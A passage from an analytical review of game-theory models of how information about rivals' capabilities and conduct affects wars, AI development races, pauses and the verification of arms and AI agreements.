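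Now suppose A wrongly believes that its chance will stay at 0.7. It expects to get 0.6 in the second period, so B can keep the peace by offering 0.7 in the first. In the second period, A discovers that it is weak and settles for 0.2.

| | What happens | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knows that its chance will fall to 0.3 | War in the first period | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| A thinks that its chance will stay at 0.7 | Peace in both periods | 0.9 | 1.1 |

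If A learns the truth, A gains 0.4 and B loses 0.6, and the war destroys the difference of 0.2. An adviser who cared only about A's interests would tell A what was coming.

Whether they fight depends on the size of the shift. If A's chance fell only to 0.5, A could count on 0.4 in the second period, and B could prevent war by giving A 0.9 or more in the first. A would then gain by learning the truth, and neither side would fight.

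In this model, A fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, and that fear can be enough to start a war even if A never expects an attack. In 1914, German leaders worried about the growth of Russia's army. Russia might have wanted to promise not to use its new strength to push into the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon thought this made German leaders much more willing to risk war, though it probably did not cause the war by itself. A rising state can sometimes solve the problem by giving away part of its new strength. In classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory were expected to let others make compensating gains.

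### Weapons still under construction

B might be rising because its economy is growing, and it can hardly be expected to stop that growth. But *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2013) points out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from a decision to invest in arms. It then matters a great deal whether A can see that decision.

Suppose A's chance falls to 0.3 only if B builds a new weapon. If B does not build it, A's chance stays at 0.7, and B gets 0.7 over the two periods. If B builds it in full view, A attacks and B gets 0.5. If B builds it unnoticed, B gets 1.1, less the price of the weapon. So if B is sure to be seen, it does not build the weapon, and there is no war. Debs and Monteiro found that peace prevails whenever decisions to build weapons are perfectly transparent. If A might miss the weapon, B is tempted to build it, and A, knowing this, may attack without conclusive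 evidence.

So accurate information about B's conduct prevents war here if B expects A to have it from the start, but it can cause one if B starts in secret and A finds out halfway.

By then, as in Bas and Coe's model, A's decision depends mostly on how much time it thinks it has left. While the weapon is years away, A loses little by waiting, since it can still attack later and the project may fail. If A wrongly thinks the weapon is almost ready, it may start a war it could have put off or avoided. If it wrongly thinks the weapon is far off, it may miss its chance to attack, which keeps the peace but leaves A worse off.

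Secrecy about arms can arise even between states that begin with no secrets. *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) models two states that invest in their armed forces, then bargain, and go to war if bargaining fails. If a rival were certain that a state had armed, it would make concessions without checking, so the state could save money by not arming. If the rival were certain that the state had not armed, it would concede nothing, and the state would gain by arming. Each state therefore has a reason to keep the other uncertain about whether it has armed, although this uncertainty creates a risk of war. Meirowitz and Sartori think this helps to explain why governments spend so much on military secrecy.

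In Kydd's spiral model, by contrast, states learn about each other from build-ups they can see. Fearon (2011) points out in *Arming and Arms Races* that states in that model, and in Kydd's 2000 work, have only one round of arming.

In his own model, Fearon assumes that two identical states know everything about each other, to see what happens without uncertainty about the rival. They can keep building weapons, one unit at a time, and attack whenever they like. An attacker wins if it has a large enough advantage in numbers. Both states build until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other stood still. They stop at two units each if an attacker needs twice as many weapons as the defender, and at five each if it needs only 1.25 times as many.

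Complete information limits this arms race but does not prevent it. States stop arming at a higher level when they are worse at spotting a sudden build-up, because a rival could get further ahead before anyone responded. In a version of the model where the chance of winning rises gradually with the number of weapons, the states may also fight at the outset if both can see that arming to a stable level would cost more than it is worth.

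### A little more information

Nearly all rivals keep secrets from each other, yet most are at peace most of the time. Erik Gartzke therefore argued in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. He compared explaining why a particular crisis led to war to explaining why a coin came up heads. Better information can still change the odds of war, and statistical studies of many disputes have looked for this effect.

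In these bargaining models, complete information reduces the chance of war to zero if there is no commitment problem. But a chapter of *Arms Races and War* that Balsgaard (2016) wrote with Thomas Jensen shows that improving information may raise the chance of war before lowering it.

In a simplified version of their model, both sides agree that each has a 0.5 chance of winning a war. War would cost A 0.1 and B either 0.1 or 0.2, with equal probability, and only B knows which. A can demand 0.6, which B will accept at either cost, or 0.7, which B will accept only if its cost is 0.2. The larger demand is worth the risk of war only if A is more than two-thirds sure that B's cost is 0.2. Before choosing, A receives an intelligence report on B's cost.

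| How often the report is right | Chance of war |
|---|---|
| 50% (no better than a coin toss) | 0% |
| 60% | 0% |
| 70% | 15% |
| 80% | 10% |
| 95% | 2.5% |
| 100% | 0% |

When the report is poor, A makes a small, safe demand. Once the report is good enough to act on, A demands more whenever it indicates a high cost, and if the report is wrong, there is a war. Further improvements make war less likely because the report is wrong less often. A always trusts the report exactly as much as its accuracy warrants, so it is never overconfident.

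In this example the uninformed A was cautious, so better information could hardly have reduced the chance of war. But Balsgaard and Jensen, using a model with three kinds of B, found that the chance of war can also rise on its way to zero when A starts with the most dangerous demand. A may at first respond to a report that B's cost is middling by making the smallest demand, which every B accepts. When A trusts such reports more, it raises its demand to the middle level, and a low-cost B will fight.

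William Reed concluded in 2003 that more precise information always makes war less likely. Balsgaard and Jensen explain that he compared crises in which states were more or less uncertain but had the same estimate on average. That is a sensible way to compare different crises, but within a single crisis a new report usually changes the estimate as well as the uncertainty around it. A state that comes to think its rival will give way has a reason to ask for more.

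## Models in which knowing a rival's capability changes how much risk is taken

In the bargaining models, information about strength matters because it affects whether rivals fight. Rivals in a technology race may never fight, but the winner's carelessness can still ruin both. How careful each racer chooses to be depends on how strong it thinks the other is.

Later models of this choice mostly build on *Racing to the Precipice*, which Armstrong and colleagues circulated in 2013 and published in a journal in 2016. With two teams, it works like this:

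- Each team has a capability, *c*. Every value between 0 and some maximum, *μ*, is equally likely.
- Each team chooses its safety, *s*, with the same tradeoff as before: the higher score, *c* − *s*, wins, and the winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if its rival wins safely. Here *e* is enmity, which runs from 0 (the team does not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

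The maximum *μ* determines how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. If *μ* is 10, this seldom changes who wins, but if *μ* is 0.5, a team that drops every precaution always beats a fully careful rival. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes *μ* as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe.

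### Three states of knowledge

Suppose first that neither team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Both choose the same safety and each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so it gains the difference, *es*, times *ε*/*μ*. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now slightly more dangerous, which costs it *ε*/2. It stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

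*es*/*μ* = 1/2, so *s* = *μ*/2*e* (or 1, if that is smaller)

If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, a strong team expects to win without cutting corners, so cutting them would mostly make its own victory more dangerous. A weak team risks less by cutting corners because it will probably lose.

To find out how much each team cuts, let *s*′ be the rate at which safety rises with capability. Scores then rise by 1 − *s*′ for each unit of capability, and a team that lowers its safety by *ε* overtakes rivals that are up to *ε*/(1 − *s*′) more capable. Its chance of winning without the cut was *c*/*μ*. Gain and cost balance when

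*es*/(1 − *s*′) = *c*, which gives *s* = *c*/(1 + *e*) (or 1, if that is smaller)

The more capable team still wins every time, and disasters come from weak winners.

Finally, suppose both capabilities are public. Call the leader's safety *S*. To overtake, the laggard would have to make up the whole gap in capability by lowering its own safety to just under *S* − gap. Winning that way is worth about *S* − gap to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*S*. The laggard therefore stays behind as long as

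(1 − *e*)*S* ≥ *S* − gap, or *S* ≤ gap/*e*

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race, so it chooses a safety of gap/*e*, or 1 if the gap is larger than *e*. If enmity is 0.5 and the gap is 0.2, for example, its safety is 0.4. To overtake, the laggard would have to cut its own safety to 0.2, for a payoff of 0.2, which is the same as it gets by staying behind (0.5 × 0.4). The laggard never overtakes, but the threat of being overtaken keeps the leader reckless. Two teams that are almost level therefore take almost no precautions, even if both are highly capable.

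Averaging over all possible pairs gives the risk of disaster:

| | Nobody knows anything | Each knows only itself | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 18.8% | 22.9% |
| *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 0.5 | 50% | 77.8% | 66.7% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, because no team can tell that it is weak or that the race is close. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (Wasser, 2026) shows something similar for ordinary contests, where rivals choose how hard to work. Contestants with no information put in less effort than those with private or complete information, but Wasser found no general ranking of private against complete. That ranking also varies in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where publishing capabilities makes the race more dangerous in the first two rows and safer in the third.

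### One gap and the average gap

These percentages describe a policy of always publishing or never publishing, chosen before anyone knows how the teams compare. Publishing one particular gap can have a much larger effect, in either direction. With *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2:

| Leader's capability | Laggard's capability | Risk if each knows only itself | Risk if each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.2 | 10% | 0% |
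| 1.8 | 1.7 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 70% | 50% |

The two safety formulas imply that publication makes a pair safer if the laggard has less than 1/(1 + *e*) of the leader's capability. With *e* = 1, this threshold is one half, and exactly half of all pairs fall below it. Publication lowers the risk by an average of 17 percentage points in those pairs and raises it by 33 points in the rest.

The harm is larger than the benefit because a leader is fully safe once its lead reaches *e*, and a bigger lead does not make it safer. When *μ* is large, many leads exceed *e*, and secrecy is safer on average. If *μ* is no larger than *e*, every increase in the lead adds safety, and publication is safer at any enmity below 1. This is why the last row of the first table shows the opposite result.

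Armstrong and colleagues explain the difference at high *μ* by the coincidence that a dangerous race requires. Under secrecy, two teams must both be weak, and the probability of that falls as 1/*μ*². With public capabilities, two teams need only be close in capability, and the probability of that falls as 1/*μ*.

Even in this small model, information about capabilities can make a race more or less dangerous. Publishing the gap lowers the danger if the gap is large and raises it if the gap is small. Someone who already knows the gap can therefore do better than the average by choosing whether to publish it.

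### Adding luck

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that is ahead by a hair wins for certain. Emery-Xu and colleagues thought this unrealistic for research, where a weaker group sometimes gets the breakthrough. They kept the rest of the set-up, with two states, and made the chance of winning depend on decisiveness, *m*:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead in performance))

A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 50 percent of the time if *m* is 0, 62 percent if *m* is 5, and 88 percent if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model reduces to Armstrong and colleagues' model.

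Luck makes close races much safer. If two states know they are equally capable and one lowers its safety by *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *εm*/4. Winning rather than losing is worth *es* to it, but the lower safety also reduces its expected payoff by *ε*/2, as before. Each state therefore chooses a safety of 2/(*me*), up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.9, they choose full safety at *m* = 2, 0.44 at *m* = 5 and 0.22 at *m* = 10, compared with zero if there were no luck.

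A state that is far behind still has little reason to accept a greater risk of disaster. At *m* = 10, giving up 0.1 of safety raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 73 percent if the two states are level, but only from 0.7 to 1.8 percent if it is half a point behind.

Under secrecy, a weak state does not know that it is hopelessly behind, so it keeps cutting corners in case its rival is weak too. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that as luck becomes more important, racers who know each other's capabilities become careful faster than racers who do not. In their main example, with *μ* = 1.44 and *e* = 0.9, public information is safer than private information until *m* reaches about 6, and riskier above that. Having no information is never more dangerous than having private information, at any value of *m*.

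The example is unusual, though. At those values, the risk without luck is 49.47 percent under private information and 49.48 percent under public information, so the extra risk from public information must shrink almost to nothing as *m* becomes very large. The extra risk is substantial with *μ* = 3 and the same enmity, where the risks without luck are 13 and 27 percent.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also give a threshold for races without luck. In print, it has public information riskier than private when *μ* is above ((*e* + 1)³ + *e*²)/3*e*. The cube looks like a slip. For *μ* of at least *e* + 1, the private risk is (*e* + 1)²/3*μ*² and the public risk is *e*/*μ* − *e*²/3*μ*², so public information is riskier when

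*μ* > ((*e* + 1)² + *e*²) / 3*e*

For *e* = 0.5, the switch comes at *μ* = 1.67 with the square and 2.42 with the cube. Public information is already riskier in the first table's case at *μ* = 2, which lies between these values. If enmity is above about 0.62, the switch comes below *μ* = *e* + 1, so public information is riskier at every *μ* of at least *e* + 1. For *e* = 0.9, the switch comes at almost exactly *μ* = 1.44, which is why the two risks in the example are so close.

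Their main conclusion still holds after the correction, but applying it requires knowing how decisive a real race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that decisiveness is hard to quantify. They expect it to be low early on or in a new field, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high in the final stages or when the technology is a new version of an old one. If so, the same disclosure could dampen a race at the start and intensify it near the end. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different model. In its model of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people, verification slows the race during development but destabilises the final "breakout" stage.

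Armstrong and colleagues also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster, but in real races the loser may run dangerous tests too. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions count as well, both sides take less care, because each gets less of the benefit of its own caution. With *e* = 1, *μ* = 2, no luck and no information, the risk of disaster rises from zero to 50 percent if the two sides' precautions count equally.

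In a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager advise readers not to change their minds too much because of any one model, including their own.

### What a secret is worth

In all these comparisons, both racers have the same kind of knowledge, whereas spying gives it to only one of them. Emery-Xu and colleagues left espionage for later work, but Armstrong and colleagues' formulas are enough to work out a simple case.

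Suppose team A secretly learns team B's capability. B does not suspect this, so it chooses the same level of safety as before. A can then choose the highest level of safety that still beats B, or let B win if that is better for A.

| Who knows the rival's capability | A's average payoff | B's average payoff | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | | | |
| Neither | 0.333 | 0.333 | 33.3% |
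| Only A, in secret | 0.500 | 0.167 | 33.3% |
| Both, publicly | 0.292 | 0.292 | 41.7% |
| *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 0.5 | | | |
| Neither | 0.167 | 0.167 | 77.8% |
| Only A, in secret | 0.204 | 0.157 | 75.9% |
| Both, publicly | 0.250 | 0.250 | 66.7% |

In the bitter race at the top, A's payoff rises by half, entirely at B's expense. The risk of disaster stays the same because A's extra care against weak rivals offsets its reduced care against strong ones. An adviser who served only A would pass the information on, and B's adviser would do the same for B. If both sides end up knowing, and each knows that the other knows, both are worse off than when they started. Both would benefit from an agreement not to spy, but each would want to break it.

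In the race at the bottom, A also gains by spying, but it gains more if both sides know everything, so rivals like these would do better to disclose their capabilities to each other.

Learning even their own capability can leave both teams worse off. When *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2 and neither team knows either team's capability, both are fully safe and each gets 0.5 on average. If one team secretly measures its own capability, it can cut corners when it finds that it is weak, which raises its average payoff to 0.521. If both teams do this and expect it of each other, each gets 0.333.

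### Laggards that gamble

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, shows when a state that is far behind does not give up. In the models discussed so far it always does, which is why a large gap reduces risk in them. In this model, two states race over many rounds. Each has a level of knowledge, from 1 to 3, that both can see and that grows by chance. In each round, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. At level 3 the technology is completely safe.

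In one numerical example, a state that deploys at the limit of its knowledge causes a disaster 11 percent of the time, and a state that deploys one level below its limit does so 1 percent of the time. A state at level 1 must accept the 11 percent risk to deploy anything. If it reaches level 2, it can deploy something equally powerful at a 1 percent risk.

If enmity is high and the laggard's weaker technology has a fair chance of winning, the laggard gambles on it, and the race becomes safer if the laggard catches up. If enmity is moderate, or the technology is poor, the laggard waits, and the race becomes more dangerous if it catches up. The leader may also hurry to end the race before a desperate laggard causes a disaster.

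Stafford and his co-authors compare this to runners near the finish. A runner who is some way back but still in contention has the strongest reason to take a short cut, while those far behind give up and those who are level can hope to win fairly. *Hail Mary Pass* (2023) similarly finds that in contests where players can make risky moves, a follower that is not too far behind stays in and hopes to catch up by gambling.

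In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a laggard cannot gain by taking more risk, because the leader knows exactly how far it must lower its safety to stay ahead. But in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that deploys now may win. Telling a state that it is behind will therefore reduce its risk-taking only if it believes it has no real chance of winning or can accept losing.

Knowledge levels are always public in this model, so it cannot compare openness with secrecy, but it does bear on information about the technology's hazards. In another example, with enmity at 0.3, both states hold back at least partly when deploying at the limit carries a risk of more than about 20 percent. When the risk is below about 17 percent, they deploy their most powerful version at every stage. Making a technology somewhat safer can therefore raise the total danger. Good news about a hazard might do the same: if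 two states believed that the risk was 25 percent and then learned that it was 16, both would have reason to start deploying. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) points out that a public warning about a hazard can also reveal how far the sender has got.

### More than two racers

Adding racers can matter more than anything the racers know about each other. With *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these risks:

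| | Nobody knows anything | Each knows only itself | Each knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| Five teams | 60% | 66.7% | 67.2% |

With five teams, publishing everyone's capability adds only half a percentage point to the risk. More teams generally make the race more dangerous, but when *μ* is high and capabilities are private, extra teams can make it safer. This is because only weak teams skimp on safety, and the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak.

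*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the number of racers affects risk when firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to cause disaster if it arrives. Beyond a certain number of firms, the race continues even though each firm expects AGI to harm it more than help it. A firm that dropped out would still suffer from a disaster caused by another, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins," as Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026).

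Giving every firm more resources always speeds up the race. It also makes the race safer when there are few firms, because they spend part of the money on precautions, but more dangerous when there are many.

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also find that a firm can gain by committing to go slowly, if its competitors believe it, because they should respond by slowing down too. In this case, information about what a rival will do calms the race, while information about a rival's capability calms or intensifies it depending on the gap between the competitors.

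### What the simple race leaves out

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their level of safety once and never revise it, so, as *Racing to Ruin* (2026) notes, the question of monitoring a rival does not arise. If racers can react to each other, information also lets each side hold back on condition that the other does. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can speed up or pause at any time, and find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while. The longer a firm can hide them, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds. Secrecy that makes a one-shot race safer could therefore prevent firms from agreeing to slow down.

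The model also assumes that everyone knows the range of possible capabilities, so a team may be uncertain about its rival but is never systematically wrong. Real teams can be, and the effect of correcting them depends on the direction of their mistake. Suppose *e* = 1, and two teams both believe that the gap between them is 0.1 when it is really 1.3. The leader will choose a safety of 0.1, but would choose 1 if it knew the true gap. If they instead believe that the gap is 1.3 when it is really 0.1, learning the truth would lower the leader's safety from 1 to 0.1. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the American missile build-up after 1957 as a case in which a state wrongly thought it was behind.

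The model also holds enmity fixed, although openness might change it. Armstrong and colleagues mention that secrecy can get in the way of building trust. That effect could outweigh everything else in the model. At *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, hiding capabilities lowers the risk from 41.7 to 33.3 percent, while halving enmity and keeping capabilities public lowers it to 22.9 percent. The model can't be used to determine whether openness about capabilities reduces enmity by nearly that much. Armstrong and colleagues also leave out enmities above 1, where a team would rather see a disaster than a rival's success.

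Emery-Xu and colleagues also assume that the racers cannot make a deal, arguing that the prize is too large and sudden to divide. But Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, find that a leader and a laggard can sometimes avoid a race through a pact that neither has a reason to break. The laggard gives up one kind of technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries. Whether the pact can hold depends partly on the size of the gap between them. Accurate information about each other's capabilities would therefore be useful to rivals seeking such a deal, even if it would make them more reckless after talks failed.

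## Models of observing whether a rival has stopped

Rivals who would both like to stop racing need to know whether the other has really stopped. Models of capability don't cover this because it concerns conduct. In January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, both said they would favour a pause if their competitors paused too. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (July 2026, revised August), examines why firms that all want to stop might fail to do so.

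### Stopping in full view

In the model, two firms advance a technology at the same speed until each chooses to stop, and a firm that stops cannot restart. A firm's profits rise as its own technology improves and fall as its rival's technology improves. Development may also cause a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The risk depends on the more advanced firm's technology and lasts until both firms have stopped.

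Suppose a firm's profits grow at a rate of 0.5 a year while it develops and shrink at 0.25 a year while its rival develops. The risk of a disaster that would wipe out the firm's profits starts at a rate of 0.1 a year and rises. If the rival had already stopped, the firm would continue until this risk reached 0.5 a year, the rate at which its profits grow.

Suppose both firms are still racing when the risk reaches 0.5. If firm A stops, firm B sees it at once. B has nothing more to gain from developing, so it stops too. A can foresee this, so it knows that stopping will end the race. Continuing would be worse for A, which would not want to continue even if B had stopped. So in any equilibrium, development goes no further than a risk of 0.5.

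The cap can still be very high. If the risk grows at a rate of 0.4 a year, the firms reach the cap after four years, with a 63 percent chance of disaster by then. Both would do better under a binding agreement to stop when the risk reached 0.25, which would take 2.3 years and carry a 31 percent chance of disaster. But between a risk of 0.25 and the cap, a firm that saw its rival stop would keep going and profit from its lead. Immediate observation therefore lets the firms stop together once neither wants to go on alone, but does not make them stop earlier.

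### Noticing too late

*Racing to Ruin* then supposes that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a delay of random length. During the delay, the firm that stopped falls behind and the danger continues. If the delay is long enough on average, neither firm gains by stopping first. Racing forever is then an equilibrium, in which a disaster is certain to happen eventually. In another equilibrium, both firms stop because each expects the other to.

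In the paper's numerical example, profits grow and shrink at the same rates as above, firms discount the future at 0.1 a year, and the risk of disaster is constant at 1 a year, which means a 63 percent chance in any year of racing. In multiples of its current annual profits, a firm's future is worth:

- 10 if both firms stop now,
- 1.18 if both race forever,
- 0.74 if it stops and its rival never does.

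In this model, racing forever is an equilibrium only if a rival takes more than 15 years on average to notice that the other side has stopped. A safe future is worth so much more than the race that stopping is worthwhile even with a modest chance that the rival notices in time.

With faster detection, every equilibrium ends in a stop, though it may not be prompt. Each firm would like to stop second because it would then have the better technology, so both may hold out for a while. The expected time they hold out shrinks roughly in line with the detection delay.

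### Waiting for proof

Distrust does more damage than delay in this model. Suppose each firm thinks that its rival might be the kind that never stops, whatever it sees. The first version of *Racing to Ruin* defines trust as a firm's belief that its rival is not like this. With the numbers above and an average delay of three years, there are three zones:

- **Low trust (below 7.5 percent).** Nobody ever stops, in any equilibrium.
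- **Intermediate trust (7.5 to 24 percent).** Sensible firms may both stop immediately, but racing forever is also an equilibrium.
- **High trust (above 24 percent).** Racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm would gain by stopping first and hoping that its rival followed.

Faster detection changes the boundaries between these zones, and not always for the better. The next table shows what each choice is worth to a firm that thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival is sensible.

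| Average delay before a firm notices a stop | 3 years | 1 year | 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| *If a sensible rival would stop now* | | | |
| Stop now too | 1.51 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Keep going until the rival's stop is visible | 1.46 | 1.65 | 1.82 |
| *If a sensible rival would wait for proof* | | | |
| Stop first | 0.89 | 1.07 | 1.31 |
| Race forever | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.18 |

If it takes three years to see whether a rival has stopped, waiting for proof is dangerous, so a firm that expects a sensible rival to stop will stop as well. With a one-year delay, waiting is the better choice, so both firms would wait and they cannot stop together. Neither will stop first, because the other would still take too long to follow, and both race to ruin. With a three-month delay, a sensible rival would follow so quickly that stopping first is better than racing.

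In the model, firms no longer stop early when the delay falls below about 2.3 years, but stopping becomes worthwhile again below about seven months. Even with a three-month delay, the upper bound on the chance that two sensible firms race forever is 56 percent. That bound would be under half a percent if each firm thought the other had a 50 percent chance of being sensible.

This reversal happens only when trust is between about 7 and 12 percent. Above that range, ruin is not certain at any delay. But the range depends on the model's parameters. If the risk of disaster is 0.6 a year and firms discount the future at 0.3, the range is 57 to 70 percent, so the reversal can also happen between firms that mostly trust each other.

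### When inspectors learn too much

A racer could shorten the delay by letting its rival send inspectors. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why states seldom do. In their model, one state might arm while another watches it with spies and satellites. The watching state can learn more if the first state lets inspectors in. For a deal to hold, the chance of inspectors catching cheating must be high enough to deter it. But the inspectors must not learn so much about the first state's targets and weaknesses that the watching state would rather attack, or arm, than keep the deal.

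Suppose a state no longer gains from cheating once inspectors can visit 60 percent of its military bases. If the other state would attack after seeing 80 percent of them, a deal can work with between 60 and 80 percent of bases open. If it would attack after seeing 40 percent, no level of inspection can both deter cheating and avoid an attack.

Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. In their model, accurate information about conduct always helps. But inspectors often cannot get it without also learning about the state's capabilities.

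The main case is Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Spies and satellites could not provide that proof, because Iraq had kept most of its biological programme hidden until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Inspectors needed access to Saddam's palaces and to his Special Security Office, which was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam.

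The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam at the time, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites that were sensitive for this reason. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, but Iraq had a strong reason to obstruct inspectors even if it had none.

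Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this tradeoff Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war in 2003. Their evidence for this conclusion is weaker than their evidence about Iraq's motives. They point out that the Iraq Survey Group established the truth at modest cost, but it did so only after the invasion had removed Saddam's government. The United States might also have found another reason to act if it wanted Saddam out of power.

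Other cases fit the theory without relying on such a large counterfactual. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies and reporters could easily see under construction. They did not manage to limit armies or air forces, where limits would have required inspections. The British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how far its stocks of war material had dwindled.

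In the 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept them itself. The final treaty allowed narrower inspections. At one Soviet factory, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles.

According to Coe and Vaynman, the arms races they studied account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That figure shows how large these rivalries were, but not how much of the spending better inspection methods would have prevented.

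### Checking a pause in AI

Even a workable inspection system may become inadequate if the technology keeps changing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to stop making their AI more capable while continuing safety research. One is six months behind the other. If it secretly resumed work on capabilities on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up, rather than six, because about 80 percent of its initial progress comes from learning from the leader, and it has less to learn as the gap closes.

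During the pause, both countries keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months. A country that starts cheating later therefore catches up faster, even though the visible gap in capability has not changed.

| Month when cheating starts | Months needed to catch up | Slowest average detection time that deters cheating | Would both countries pay for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 months | Yes |
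| 12 | 8.6 | 22 months | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 months | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 months | No |

These detection times are longer than the time needed to catch up because a 32 percent chance of getting caught is enough to make cheating not worth the risk. If a country cheated anyway, it would succeed 68 percent of the time. Inspectors would need to be much faster to prevent cheating reliably.

In Gan's main example, the pause is sustainable until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents the pause from ever beginning. At the original cost, the pause also cannot begin if the follower has as much computing power as the leader, because the follower could then catch up in 4.4 months.

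Gan chose the countries' payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. Whatever values are chosen, the time to respond shrinks only because computing power grows. If the agreement also froze each side's computing power, a country that cheated in month 24 would still need 12 months to catch up. Inspectors would then have to check how many chips each side had, as well as how it was using them.

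Better algorithms could also shorten the time, so *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes restricting some research as well as large training runs. The research restrictions may be harder to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that researchers need computing power to test their ideas and that few people can currently advance the frontier, but that AI will probably automate much of this research.

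Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways to check large-scale computing:

- security features inside AI chips,
- devices that intercept data passing between chips,
- sensors that measure things such as power use,
- whistleblower programmes,
- interviews with staff,
- national intelligence.

They hope the technical methods could confirm what a data centre is doing without exposing its models or code, as the sensor at the missile factory did. But engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of these tools, and Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around them until there is much more research. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state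 might spend billions of dollars evading the checks.

Gan counts the resources monitoring uses but leaves out the security risk that Coe and Vaynman describe. If inspections also exposed secrets, countries would allow less monitoring, and the pause would end sooner or never begin.

### What happens to a cheat

Detecting a violation helps only if someone responds to it, and none of these models has an outside enforcer. In *Racing to Ruin*, nobody can punish a rival. Stopping is permanent, so a firm stops only because it expects the other to follow. Coe and Vaynman assume that a state that detects cheating ends the deal and resumes arming, or goes to war.

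In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the later paper in which firms can pause and resume, the threat is a new race. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and firms face no risk of disaster if their technology advances no faster. How quickly they must detect cheating depends on how dangerous it is to go faster. Take firms whose profits change at the same rates as before, who discount the future at 0.3 a year, and who could develop twice as fast as safety research advances. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas then give these limits:

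| Risk of disaster when technology outpaces safety | Longest delay at which firms can sustain restraint |
|---|---|
| 0.10 a year | None, even with immediate detection |
| 0.15 a year | 14 months |
| 0.20 a year | 4.5 years |
| 0.25 a year or more | Any delay |

Greater danger makes restraint easier here because a firm that races ahead endangers itself. At the highest level of risk, a firm would be worse off racing ahead alone even if its rival never responded, so no threat of a response is needed to hold it back. But unless detection is instant, both firms racing is also an equilibrium at every level of risk, because a firm whose rival races is in danger whether or not it races too.

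In Gan's model, greater danger can instead weaken the threat that deters cheating. The leader is supposed to restart its own programme if the follower cheats, and in the main example it would rather do that than let the follower win. But Gan also runs the model with the risks from the scenario it is based on, in which a race from the start of the pause has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then rather keep waiting than join the race. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race is survivable enough to make the threat believable. At the original cost of monitoring, the agreement can then hold until month 10.4.

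## Models of what rivals choose to reveal

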